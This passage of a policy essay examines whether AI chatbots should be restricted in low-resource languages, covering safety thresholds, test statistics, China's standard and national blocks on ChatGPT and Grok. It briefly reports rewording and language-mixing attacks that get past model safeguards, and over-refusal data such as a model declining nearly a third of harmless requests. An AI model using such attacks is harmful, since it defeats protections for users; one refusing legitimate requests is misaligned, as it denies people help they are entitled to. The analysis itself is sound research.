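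Users who trust a company's poorly supported claim that its system works in their language are worse placed to consent than users who have heard nothing. Bhatia and Vashistha (2026) note in *Can the bot really ‘speak your language’?* that some large developers say their systems work in 20 or even more than 100 languages. Many of those developers rely on general-knowledge tests such as MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions were written in English and then translated. The Bengali version still includes a question about the First Amendment to the US Constitution, though one about Article 19 of the Indian constitution would be more useful to Bengali speakers.

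The obvious reply is that holding the system back is paternalistic. Most adults can understand and act on the warning "Nobody has tested this system for safety in your language." People join drug trials on similar terms, after doctors tell them the size of the risk is unknown. If that is enough for consent to an experimental drug, it is hard to see why a chatbot needs more, at least when the user is an adult and is the only person at risk. The consent argument then supports a warning label, a much milder measure than exclusion.

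Warning users and letting them decide works less well when someone else bears the risk. A nurse may use a translation tool to write discharge instructions, or an official may use one to read an asylum application. The patient and the applicant never see the warning, and often couldn't refuse the tool's use if they did. One could fairly ask a hospital to stop using an untested tool on its patients while leaving those patients free to use it at home.

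Children are another exception, though even here the panel is far from favouring bans. Its members report serious harm from AI companions (chatbots designed to act as friends or partners), and say that a company can make it worse by adding crude translation to offer the product in more languages. But they conclude that banning all generative AI for minors would deny them useful educational and medical applications and leave adults unprotected. They prefer laws that give companies a reason to build safer products.

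Holding a system back can also be paternalistic towards governments. If an American company or regulator keeps a system out of Ethiopia for Ethiopians' own good, it overrides whatever their government and citizens might have decided. Letting the host government decide avoids that problem, but Bhatia and Vashistha ask whether the government or the people should get to say that a model works in a language, and point out that marginalised groups may disagree with their government. Governments could also abuse the power to decide. Lucas and colleagues cite Freedom House, a US organisation that monitors political rights, which counted at least 22 countries that require platforms to use automated moderation to remove speech the authorities dislike. Such a government could use a language-safety rule as a pretext for censorship, and this would be hard to detect because so few people can check a safety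 score in the languages concerned.

### Incentives

Companies may not make their systems safe in less common languages unless they have to. Lucas and colleagues argue that development teams will rationally underinvest in these languages unless safety in many languages is a core requirement.

Cost is a poor excuse for not running at least a basic test. Kanepajs and colleagues also ran 100 harmless requests in each language, which made 24,000 answers across the five models. They put the fees at $134.54, or about half a cent per answer. That excludes staff time and the native speakers a good test needs, but it is tiny compared with the more than $100 million they say a leading model cost to develop.

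Repairs can also require few resources. One study used 900 prompts, half of which required local knowledge, to cut the rate of successful attacks by more than half. Cohere trained an existing model, Aya 101, on examples of appropriate refusals translated into 101 languages. This reduced harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 78–89%, as judged by human experts, but also lowered the general quality of the model's answers.

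Lucas and colleagues are more pessimistic about repairs of this kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that people don't have to grade every one. Lucas and colleagues report that in low-resource languages, reward models picked the better of two answers only 49–50% of the time, no better than chance. They conclude that safety has to be built in earlier in training, and cite the 78–89% reduction as proof that this works. But Cohere says it achieved that reduction by fine-tuning a model it had already trained. If so, a company facing a deadline could probably make its model safer without retraining it from scratch.

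The weakness of the incentive argument is that companies may respond to a threshold by leaving. A company will pay for testing and repair if it expects to earn more than that from speakers of the language, but otherwise leaving is cheaper. Hausa and Bengali have tens of millions of speakers or more and might be worth the effort. Tigrinya has far fewer, many of them poor, and companies might give it up readily. The threat would be least effective for the languages that most need help, unless several countries made it together or a country with a large market made it on their behalf.

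Leaving would also remove the use and revenue that might support improvement. Lucas and colleagues note that when a system wrongly refuses people, some of them switch to another language, so less text accumulates in their own. Exclusion would presumably have the same effect on a larger scale. Other users could also lose a little. Cohere found that adding languages to one stage of training improved a model's overall performance, and that training it on local harms made it better at avoiding harms recognised everywhere.

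Still, the Facebook case is a warning against relying on use and revenue to make companies improve safety. Millions of people in Myanmar used the site for years before the company hired enough Burmese speakers, which it did after a public scandal. AI companies have a more mixed record. Within about two years, they closed most of the gap between languages in how often their systems refuse single harmful questions, without any country threatening to exclude them over it. But the United Nations panel cites recent studies in which general performance in under-represented languages isn't catching up with that in dominant ones, even though over a billion people now use conversational AI every week.

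One possible explanation is self-interest, as with exporting states. Misuse of a system through Zulu prompts can embarrass a company in English-language newspapers, but a wrong dosage given in Tigrinya probably won't. If so, companies need outside pressure mainly on accuracy.

The best-known proposal for using a large market to put pressure on developers might not address accuracy in most languages. Kanepajs and colleagues want the European Union to require developers of the most capable models to report test results. They expect other countries to benefit, because companies supply the same models worldwide. But the reports on misuse would cover all languages, while those on capability would cover only the EU's 24 official languages, at least initially. A company could therefore comply without checking, for example, whether its system can translate "antibiotics" into Tigrinya.

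### Weak remedies

The same mistake can have very different consequences in two countries. In *Unequal Risk, Unequal Reward*, Maung Maung and McBride (2023) give the example of a chatbot that invents something damaging about a private person, who might sue for defamation in a stable democracy but might be persecuted in a country with a history of violent conflict. Maung Maung and McBride call countries "risk-critical" if they have both such a history and a low-resource language, and count at least 30 among the 188 countries where ChatGPT was then available. Many of these countries have economies smaller than the revenues of the companies they would have to regulate. At the time, OpenAI's system for reporting problems was available only in English.

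Orembo argues that international safety proposals tend to assume working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, and a press that exposes failures. A transparency report can be a reasonable tool in countries that have these institutions, because someone will act on what it reveals, but it may achieve nothing elsewhere. This is a serious problem for anyone who prefers disclosure to restriction, since disclosure would work worst in the countries where errors do the most damage.

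The premise that weak institutions make harm worse is plausible, but the support for it is mostly reasoning and examples, and neither article measures how much worse the harm is. The argument also applies to countries better than to languages. By Kanepajs and colleagues' definition, about 2.2 million people in the European Union have a low-resource language as their mother tongue, and they can complain to the same regulators as everyone else. Someone who uses a chatbot in fluent English in a country with no working courts has no better remedy than a neighbour who uses it in Hausa. The argument would therefore justify stricter conditions for every language spoken in such a country, including well-tested ones.

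A state that can't make a foreign company pay damages will also struggle to keep that company out, and the United Nations panel confirms that most states, including many rich ones, can't assess the most capable models themselves. The company or the exporting state would therefore have to impose the restriction, which again raises the objection that outsiders are deciding for other people.

Countries with weak courts also tend to have too few doctors, lawyers and teachers. A poor chatbot may do more damage in these countries, but it may also replace less professional help.

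### What people would use instead

Each of these arguments compares a system in one language with the same system in English, or with a tested version that doesn't exist yet. But a person in Asmara has to choose between the system as it is and something else, so a restriction protects her only if the alternative is better.

Whether blocking a chatbot helps people depends on what they would do without it. In an invented example, 100 people ask a chatbot whether a child's fever needs treatment, and it misleads 10 of them. A block helps if all 100 go to a nurse who misleads two, but hurts them if they get no advice and 30 wait too long. A safety test measures only the chatbot's error rate, so it can't show which of these would happen.

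If a system were held back, some people would turn to another one. Lucas and colleagues say false refusals push users towards less regulated tools, but they rely on earlier research about content moderation and don't measure this for chatbots. Any who did switch could end up with a less safe system, because the evidence of weak safeguards outside English is strongest for small open-weight models, which are also the hardest to block.

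The evidence that AI helps in places with few doctors is encouraging, but it comes from purpose-built tools used by professionals. According to the United Nations panel, health workers in Rwanda responded well to a clinical support tool that translates into and from Kinyarwanda, though this doesn't show that patients became healthier. Later studies in Kenya found better outcomes from similar support, but in English, the best-tested language. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The Indian programme worked alongside an existing care network that could treat the people it identified, and the panel found that health benefits generally depended on such networks and on reliable translation. These results are good evidence against keeping all AI out of a country, but weak evidence that an untested general chatbot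 is better than no advice.

Access to an AI system can also leave people worse off than having none. The panel describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school mathematics students in Türkiye. In practice sessions, students using an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than students without AI, and those using a version designed to give hints instead of answers scored 127% higher. In a later assessment, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, and the hint-giving version reduced that harm. The experiment did not study language gaps, but it shows that some help is not always better than none. It also suggests that changing a product can do more good than withdrawing it.

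The result of the comparison probably depends on the use. A hospital or an asylum office can usually hire an interpreter. If it has to stop using an untested translation tool and hires one, the institution pays most of the cost and the patient or applicant gets something safer. A villager with a sick child at night may have no substitute. Restrictions on institutions are therefore easier to defend than restrictions on individuals, even when both use the same tool for the same purpose.

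Even if a company blocked only the risky subjects, users would lose a good part of the chatbot's value. The panel cites a report that one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness. If a chatbot stopped discussing health in Tigrinya, some speakers would be safer, but others would lose the only advice they had. The tests of language gaps can't show which group is larger, because they compare one language with another, not users with non-users.

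### What current authors ask for

Most people who make these arguments want testing and disclosure, and don't draw the conclusions in the table at the start of this section.

| Source | Main request | Position on withholding systems |
|---|---|---|
| Orembo | A regional safety institute working through the African Union; African languages in international safety tests | Doesn't propose it |
| United Nations panel | None, because its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it | Finds that systems aren't ready for high-stakes use unless adapted, constrained and tested for the language and culture |
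| Cohere | Reports on which languages a model covers; safety data from people who know the languages and cultures | Doesn't propose it |
| Kanepajs and colleagues | Compulsory reporting in the EU; public money for data | Considers a required score premature, but possible later |
| Lucas and colleagues | Compulsory safety reporting by language, including false refusals | Where a system misses a threshold, its documentation should say so |
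| Maung Maung and McBride | Better safeguards, and user-reporting systems in local languages | Doesn't propose it |
| Bhatia and Vashistha | Independent tests written in the languages concerned | Wants experts to be able to reject a system "when necessary" |

None of these sources calls for keeping a general chatbot out of a country. The panel's finding comes closest to a case for restriction, but it concerns high-stakes settings such as clinics, so a health ministry could act on it without blocking anything people use at home. The panel's position may develop, since the United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. Bhatia and Vashistha don't say whether rejecting a system would mean a hospital declining to buy it or a government banning it.

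Kanepajs and colleagues give a practical reason for requiring only disclosure. In 2024 there was no agreed set of tests across languages, so a government had no sound basis for demanding a particular score. They expect that to change, and cite the EU's carbon emissions rules, which first required disclosure and later set limits. They also admit that reporting requirements can become a formality.

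Lucas and colleagues address a different worry, that any common standard would impose Western values on everyone else. They would apply universal standards only to harms that are recognised everywhere, such as child sexual abuse material and instructions for making weapons. Communities would define local harms, such as caste-based slurs, for themselves. This division is reasonable for refusals but helps less with medical errors, such as mistaking an insecticide for an antibiotic. Communities hardly disagree about such errors, and the difficulty is finding someone to check for them.

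The proposal also leaves a gap that a supporter of restrictions would want to fill. A company that missed the threshold in Hausa would have to publish that result, but could keep offering the system in Hausa as before.

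## How would a safety threshold be set for a language and applied to a country?

A government that wanted to do more than make companies publish their test results would need a safety threshold, a result that a system must reach before a company may offer it in a language or country. An absolute threshold sets the same fixed limit for every language, such as a harmful-response rate of at most 5%. A parity threshold limits how much worse a language may score than English. A worst-language rule judges the whole system by its lowest-scoring language, so a system that fails in one language is barred everywhere.

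The same system can pass one of these rules and fail another. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested eight open-weight models on 200 harmful requests, in English and in translation, using a dataset that covers 60 languages. They also put harmless details into the same sentences to measure how often the models wrongly refused. The table applies two invented limits to five of the models' average results on the translated requests: a harmful-response rate of at most 5%, and a gap of at most 3 percentage points from English.

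| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, translated (average) | False refusals | 5% absolute limit | 3-point parity limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% | Pass | Pass |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% | Pass | Pass |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% | Pass | Pass |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% | Fail | Pass |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% | Fail | Fail |

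A real rule would apply to each language separately, including English, where Gemma would fail the 5% limit. Results in some languages may also be much worse than the averages.

Llama passes the parity test because it does worse in English than in translation. The models in Marx and Dunaiski's scripted conversations would also pass, because they did worst in English. So would a system that answered 40% of harmful requests in every language. A company could meet a parity threshold by weakening its English safeguards.

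A parity rule must also specify whether it limits the difference between the two rates or their ratio. On a second set of 500 requests, Gemma's harmful-response rate rose from 0.8% in English to 3.2% in translation. The difference is 2.4 percentage points, but the translated rate is four times the English rate. Gemma would therefore pass a limit of 3 points but fail any ratio limit below four. The ratio is also undefined when the English rate is zero, as Olmo's was.

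An absolute threshold avoids these problems but depends heavily on the choice of test. Apertus-v1.5-8B, another of the eight models, answered 1.8% of harmful requests that the team had adapted to local cultures. When the team reworded such requests to get past safeguards, the rate was 24.6%. The model would meet a 5% limit on the first test but not on the second. An absolute limit applied to tests with long conversations would probably have excluded every model Marx and Dunaiski tested for English speakers as well.

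The worst-language rule suits deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose whichever language works best. Lucas and colleagues want developers to publish the worst gap across all tested languages, as well as the gap between English and each language. But if the rule were a condition of sale, it would deny a system to Hindi speakers because the system failed in Hausa. It would also give companies a reason to test fewer languages, since a system could fail in any language they added.

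An absolute threshold makes the most sense for ordinary users, because the harm they suffer depends on how often the system fails them, not on how well it serves English speakers. The gap from English is still worth publishing because it shows where a developer has neglected a language.

### Why a limit on harmful answers is not enough

GPT-OSS-20B easily passes both limits in the table, but it refused nearly a third of the harmless requests. This trade-off may be common. *PowerBench* (2026) cites two earlier test sets on which models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more safe ones. A company under pressure to lower its harmful-response rate in Amharic could therefore make its system refuse more Amharic requests overall, including harmless ones. A limit on the false-refusal rate in the same language would prevent this.

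To know what has gone wrong, testers need to measure separately how often a model answers harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) did this because a model that follows instructions badly in a language might do badly on everything. Instead, the models often answered harmful requests in low-resource languages and still answered harmless ones. Simply being more cautious would have affected how they responded to both kinds of request.

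A limit on false refusals is useful only if the requests used to test it are actually harmless. Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts fluent in 11 languages to check a sample of their prompts. The experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. If about a third of the supposedly harmless requests could pass for harmful, some of GPT-OSS-20B's refusals were reasonable. Qwen3.5-27B declined only 3.5% of the same kind of request, so the difference between the two models is real, but a legal limit of 5% would need a test with much more reliable labels.

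Even with both limits, a system can pass because it doesn't understand the language. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted answers to harmful prompts into harmful answers, refusals and "deflections", meaning answers that miss the point. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave harmful answers to only 2.4% of the prompts in seven African languages, so it would pass a 5% limit, but it deflected 44.0% of them. It also deflected 21.9% of the prompts in English, which it presumably understood, so some deflections may be a polite way of declining. But the rate was twice as high in the African languages, which suggests that it often failed to understand those prompts.

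A deflection isn't a refusal either, so a limit on false refusals wouldn't catch a system that deflects harmless questions. A workable threshold therefore needs a third number, a minimum share of legitimate requests that the system answers usefully. For medical uses, a useful answer would also have to be accurate.

The choice of rule also matters for recent commercial models. In the same test, GPT-5.2's harmful-response rate rose from 5.8% in English to 9.3% in the African languages, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 13.9% to 32.6%. Both models would fail a 5% limit in English as well as in the African languages. A parity limit, which would allow a gap of up to 5 percentage points from English, would pass GPT-5.2 and fail Claude Haiku 4.5. Akinode and colleagues used an automated judge for these figures and found that it agreed with native speakers less often in lower-resource languages, so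 a verdict close to either limit would be unreliable.

### What a test of 75 prompts can show

Gaikwad's test of a small Llama model shows that even a simple limit is hard to apply. The model gave unsafe answers to 0 of 75 prompts in English, 5 of 75 in Tagalog and 8 of 75 in Swahili. On those rates alone, it would pass a 5% limit in English but fail in Tagalog (6.7%) and Swahili (10.7%).

But another 75 prompts would have given different counts. A 95% confidence interval allows for this: it is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. One common method, the Wilson interval, uses the observed rate *p* and the number of prompts *n*:

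interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

For Swahili, *p* is 8/75, or 0.107. The formula gives 12.6% plus or minus 7.1 points, which is a range from 5.5% to 19.7%.

| Language | Unsafe answers | 95% interval | If the company must show the rate is below 5% | If the regulator must show the rate is above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 of 75 | 0–4.9% | Pass | Pass |
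| Tagalog | 5 of 75 | 2.9–14.7% | Fail | Pass |
| Swahili | 8 of 75 | 5.5–19.7% | Fail | Fail |

English narrowly passes whether the company or the regulator has the burden of proof. The Tagalog sample is too small to show whether Tagalog passes, so the result depends on who has that burden. If it falls on the company, the company has a reason to pay for a larger test. A small test favours the company if the burden falls on the regulator, because a wide interval will usually include the limit.

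The verdict for Swahili depends on the formula used to calculate the range. The more cautious "exact" method gives 4.7–19.9%, which includes 5%. The verdicts for English (0–4.8%) and Tagalog (2.2–14.9%) don't change under this method. A regulator would have to name the method before seeing any results, or the company and the regulator would each choose the one that suited them.

The same sample more clearly supports the claim that the system does worse in Swahili than in English. Gaikwad used the same 75 prompts in each language, and 8 of them failed in Swahili but not in English, while none failed only in English. If language made no difference, each of those 8 failures would have been as likely in English as in Swahili. The chance that all 8 would occur in the same language is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%. For Tagalog's 5 failures, it is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, which misses the usual 5% cutoff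 for statistical significance. A government could therefore show that the system does worse in Swahili than in English, even though not every method would show that it broke a 5% limit on failures. It could not show from these counts that the system does worse in Swahili than in Tagalog, because the two differ by only three answers.

Stricter limits need many more prompts. Suppose a company wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that its harmful-response rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of *n* prompts without a single failure would be 0.99ⁿ, so the company needs enough prompts to bring that chance below 5%:

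0.99²⁹⁸ = 5.004%, but 0.99²⁹⁹ = 4.954%

To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate in a language is below 1%, testers need to run 299 randomly sampled prompts without a failure. If the system fails once, they need 473 prompts in total, with no further failures. For a 5% limit, they need only 59 prompts without a failure, which a small team could manage in most languages.

This arithmetic assumes that the prompts are independent. Neuwinger and colleagues turned 200 English requests into more than 216,000 prompts by translating, paraphrasing and changing details, with up to 15 harmful variants of each request in each language. A company could make 300 prompts from 20 requests this way. If a model responded the same way to all variants of a request, a regulator would learn no more from the 300 prompts than from 20, and 20 passes would only rule out failure rates above about 14%.

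It also assumes that answers are graded correctly. In the joint government exercise, relying on the automated judge would have halved the measured rate of unacceptable answers for one model in Japanese. An error that large could move a language across a 5% limit, and testing more prompts would not correct it.

### Testing many languages at once

Each additional language adds another chance of a wrong result. Suppose a system meets the safety threshold in 22 languages, and each language's test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all 22 is 0.95²², or about 32%, so it has about a 68% chance of failing at least one. But a model's results in different languages probably rise and fall together to some extent, which would lower the 68% figure.

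A regulator can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence before failing any one language, but systems that exceed the limit would then pass more often. With 75 prompts per language and a 5% limit, a regulator making no correction could fail a language at 8 unsafe answers, since a system with a true rate of exactly 5% would give that many or more only 3.4% of the time. To keep the risk of wrongly failing any of 22 languages below 5%, the regulator would have to require 11 unsafe answers, so Swahili's 8 would no longer be enough. A language with a true rate of 10% would then fail only 13% of the time, down from 48%.

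The regulator would do better to retest the system with fresh prompts in any language it fails, and to act only if it fails again. This lowers the chance of wrongly failing a safe system in at least one language from 68% to about 5%. The second test should be larger than the first, so that an unsafe system is less likely to pass by luck. It would also cost little, since it covers only the languages in doubt.

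Lucas and colleagues would limit the burden differently, by testing 20 to 25 languages chosen to represent every level of resources. This is a sensible way to learn about a model in general, but it doesn't show whether the model is safe in a language outside the sample. Oppong and colleagues found that Swahili scored well on one model and badly on another, which suggests that one language is a poor guide to others.

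### From languages to countries

Safety tests evaluate a system in a particular language, so a rule that applies to a whole country has to specify which of its languages count. It could cover every official language, every language above a certain share of speakers, or enough of the largest languages to reach most of the population.

India's constitution lists 22 languages for official recognition, and the country's 2011 census, the latest with published language figures, recorded people's mother tongues. South Africa has 12 official languages, including a sign language that a test of written prompts can't cover. South Africa's 2022 census recorded the language people speak most often at home. The table compares the three rules, using a 5% cut-off for speakers and a 90% target for coverage. The last column assumes independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly failing a safe system.

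| Country | Rule | Languages to test | Population covered | Chance that a sound system fails at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Every listed language | 22 | 97% | 68% |
| India | At least 5% of speakers | 5 | 71% | 23% |
| India | 90% of the population | 11 | 92% | 43% |
| South Africa | Every official written language | 11 | 98% | 43% |
| South Africa | At least 5% of speakers | 7 | 86% | 30% |
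| South Africa | 90% of the population | 8 | 91% | 34% |

Official status is easy to check but a poor guide to which languages people need. India's list of scheduled languages includes Sanskrit, which about 25,000 people gave as their mother tongue, but leaves out Bhili, which has more than 10 million speakers.

A minimum share of the population requires more speakers in a large country than in a small one. Gujarati has about 55 million speakers in India but falls below the 5% cut-off, while Sesotho, with fewer than 5 million in South Africa, is above it. A minimum number of speakers would avoid this, but a small country might then have no qualifying languages.

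The coverage rule reaches the most people per language tested, since 11 languages cover nearly as many Indians as 22. But the people it leaves out always speak the languages with the fewest speakers, which AI systems often handle worst. All three rules also depend on what the census counts as one language. India's figure for Hindi, 44% of the population, includes about 51 million people who gave Bhojpuri as their mother tongue. A good test result in standard Hindi is weak evidence that a system handles Bhojpuri safely.

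Mother tongue may not be the right thing to count. In India's 2011 census, only about 260,000 people named English as their mother tongue, but roughly 129 million said they could speak it. Many of them may prefer to use a chatbot in English, especially if it works badly in their first language. The relevant figure, which is available to the company but not in the census, is how many people use a system in each language.

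Whichever rule a government chooses, it must also decide what to do when a system fails. Suppose a system passes in 21 of India's listed languages and fails in Santali, which about 0.6% of the population speak. Banning it from India would deny it to more than a billion people who don't speak Santali. Switching off Santali, or only medical advice in Santali, would be more proportionate, provided the system can recognise the language reliably. A country-wide ban is easier to defend when a system fails in the languages of most of the population.

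#### Borders, migrants and mixed speech

Languages cross borders, so a rule based on the share of a country's people who speak a language can treat its speakers differently in neighbouring countries. siSwati is the main language of Eswatini. South Africa probably has more siSwati speakers, but under 3% of South Africans speak it at home. Under the 5% rule, a system that failed in siSwati would be barred in Eswatini but remain available in South Africa. Neighbouring countries could avoid this by agreeing on one test per language and sharing the cost, which would also help small states that can't afford their own tests.

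Most country rules don't cover migrants' languages. Many Zimbabweans in South Africa speak Shona, which isn't an official language there, so neither the official-language rule nor a high cut-off would require a company to test its AI system in Shona. A limit attached to the language would apply to Shona speakers wherever they live.

Akinode and colleagues note that mixing two languages in one sentence is common in everyday African speech, and that earlier research found it can weaken safeguards. Their dataset includes 343 harmful prompts that mix English with each of six African languages. A system could pass tests in Yoruba and in English without being tested on the mixture of the two that people in Lagos type. A rule that switches functions off by language would also have to specify how to treat a sentence that is half Yoruba. The simplest solution is to include mixed prompts in the test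 for each language.

### China's numerical standard

China already has numerical thresholds for AI services offered to the public. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published them in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, uses the same thresholds. It took effect on 1 November 2025 as GB/T 45654-2025.

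| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 graded by people and 1,000 graded automatically | At least 90% free of all listed risks |
| Questions the system should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the system should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

These thresholds are absolute, and China limits false refusals as well as harmful answers. Providers should update the question banks at least once a month, which makes it harder to train a model on the answers.

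The samples are much larger than Gaikwad's, but the standard doesn't account for sampling error. A system that answered 15 of the 300 questions it should have refused would pass the refusal test, but its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

The 2025 standard adds that the question banks must fully cover every language the service supports, but it sets no separate pass rate for each language. In an invented example, a provider samples 900 questions in Chinese and 100 in Tibetan. The service gives 18 unacceptable answers in Chinese (2%) and 80 in Tibetan (80%). Its overall rate of acceptable answers is 90.2%, so it passes. A provider could also avoid being tested in a difficult language by not listing it as supported, even if the model still answers in it.

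The numbers have less legal force than they appear to. Only the 90% requirement is in the main text of the 2025 standard. The refusal rates and the sizes of the question banks are in an appendix marked "for reference", and the "T" in GB/T means that the standard is recommended. The standard matters in practice because it is used in the filing process for AI services. Under the 2024 document, a provider submits a safety assessment as part of that process and may carry out the assessment itself. A provider that misses a requirement explains why and describes how it plans to comply. The document doesn't say that a missed number automatically keeps a service off the market. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, a summary by a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear how far Chinese companies will follow such standards in their rush to release new models.

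China's list of 31 risks is also much broader than what researchers usually mean by a harmful answer. Eight concern "socialist core values", including inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image and promoting terrorism. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern other people's rights, including health and privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable content in services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information. These two would cover an "intravenous insecticide" error, but the appendix specifies only 20 test questions for each of them, compared with 50 for each political risk.

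The questions a system must not refuse cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so to pass, a provider's chatbot has to give acceptable answers about politics rather than avoid the subject. The same combination of limits that protects users from systems that refuse too often can therefore also serve political control.

A 95% refusal rate in China and a 95% refusal rate elsewhere would therefore measure different things, even in the same language. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions, and treats Canadian French separately from French because the rules differ. Native speakers who checked a sample agreed with the test's labels 81.6% of the time on average. Many of those cases were deliberately borderline, but with that much disagreement, a test could not reliably show whether a system met a 5% limit. The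 test includes no languages from India or sub-Saharan Africa. A government in either place could easily copy China's percentages, but it would still have to write the questions, decide which answers are unsafe, and find enough native speakers who agree.

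## Where have AI systems been kept out of a country, and did it work?

Since 2023, several governments have shut out an AI system or tried to, usually for no more than a few weeks. Their reasons were privacy, sexual images, the risk of cyberattacks and a system's answer about a prime minister. No government is known to have acted because its own tests found a system less safe in a local language than in English. But a restriction based on such tests would rely on much the same legal and technical tools, so these cases give some idea of how well it would work.

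| Case | Trigger | Instrument | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | A data leak and concerns about privacy | Emergency order under EU data protection law | Four weeks | Changes to privacy information, users' rights and age checks |
| India, "under-tested" models, 2024 | An answer from Google's Gemini about the prime minister | Non-binding advisory | Two weeks | Criticism from industry, after which a labelling duty replaced it |
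| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, Grok, 2026 | Sexual images of real women and children | Blocking by national authorities | About three weeks at most | Promises of better safeguards |
| United States, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | A report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards | Export-control letter | 18 days | New safeguards and promises to work with the government |

### India's two-week permission rule

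India came closest to restricting AI systems for lack of testing. In February 2024 a journalist asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies were "fascist". The answer angered the government, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister for information technology, called Gemini's handling of the question "malicious" and said it broke India's criminal law and its rules for online intermediaries (companies that carry other people's content).

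On 1 March, weeks before a general election, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) told companies to get its explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" models to people in the country. Companies also had to warn users that answers might be wrong, mark AI-generated material so that officials could trace it, prevent bias and threats to the election, and report back within 15 days.

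The ministry didn't say how much testing was enough. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists "untested", "significant" and "Indian Internet" among the terms that lacked a uniform definition. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, adds that it was unclear which platforms had to comply and what would happen to those that didn't. The ministry also didn't name the languages in which a company had to test, so a model with good results in English and Hindi but no results in Santali could have counted as either tested or under-tested.

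Foreign technology companies questioned the advisory's purpose and whether it could work. Start-ups warned that it could put them out of business and would favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork. Other critics compared it to the "licence raj", India's former system of industrial permits. Chandrasekhar then wrote on X that only large platforms needed permission. This added to the confusion, because the advisory made no exception for small platforms.

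On 15 March the ministry dropped the permission requirement and the 15-day report. Companies could offer an under-tested model as long as they told users that its answers might be unreliable. The new advisory was otherwise stricter. It applied to all platforms, and the ministry warned that users as well as companies could face prosecution. The Indian law firm JSA, in *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*, points out that the ministry still hadn't explained what "under-tested" meant or which law gave it the power to issue such advisories. JSA also found the suggested "consent pop-up" confusing, because such a pop-up asks users to agree to something and the ministry only wanted companies to inform them.

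The permission rule probably kept no AI systems out of India. Advisories aren't binding in Indian law, and no refusal is known from those two weeks. But the episode supports the worry that governments could use a testing rule for political ends. The Internet Governance Project compares Gemini with Krutrim, a newly launched Indian chatbot that gave many inaccurate and invented answers. Krutrim received much less attention, although its faults were closer to what "unreliable" normally means.

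### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI had a data breach involving ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment details (Italian news agency AGI, *Raccolta illecita di dati*, 2023). Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It cited its power under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to limit data processing temporarily (Garante, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023).

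The order had other grounds besides the leak. Garante Privacy (2024) restated them in a later decision, and they included false information about people in ChatGPT's answers and the lack of any age check, although OpenAI said the service was for people over 13. The order didn't require internet providers to block anything. OpenAI itself blocked users in Italy and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that tracks media law.

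In April the regulator gave OpenAI a list of changes to make by the end of the month. It said in its public notice, *ChatGPT*, that it would lift the suspension if OpenAI made them. OpenAI explained its use of data more fully, asked users to confirm their age, and let people in Europe object to their data being used for training. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. One country's order had changed the product for people in other countries, as supporters of using large markets to pressure developers would hope.

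The complaint about false information came closest to a language-specific safety gap, and OpenAI did the least about it. People could now have false information about themselves deleted, but OpenAI said it couldn't yet correct it. The regulator let the service return anyway. The regulator was also concerned with false statements about individuals in any language, and didn't require a test of whether ChatGPT was less accurate in Italian.

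Italy and other countries have since restricted other systems on privacy grounds. In January 2025 the Italian regulator ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. South Korea's regulator got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app from February to April.

### The blocks on Grok

In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, to turn photographs of women and children into sexual images. Indonesia blocked Grok first, then Malaysia and the Philippines did. All three soon restored access after receiving promises.

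X Corp promised Indonesia in writing that it would improve the service and obey the law, and said it had already limited access to some features, according to The Independent's *Indonesia lets Elon Musk's Grok back online under tight supervision*. Malaysia restored access after X promised "additional preventive and security measures", Free Malaysia Today reported. xAI told the Philippines that it would adapt Grok to the local market and exclude all pornographic content.

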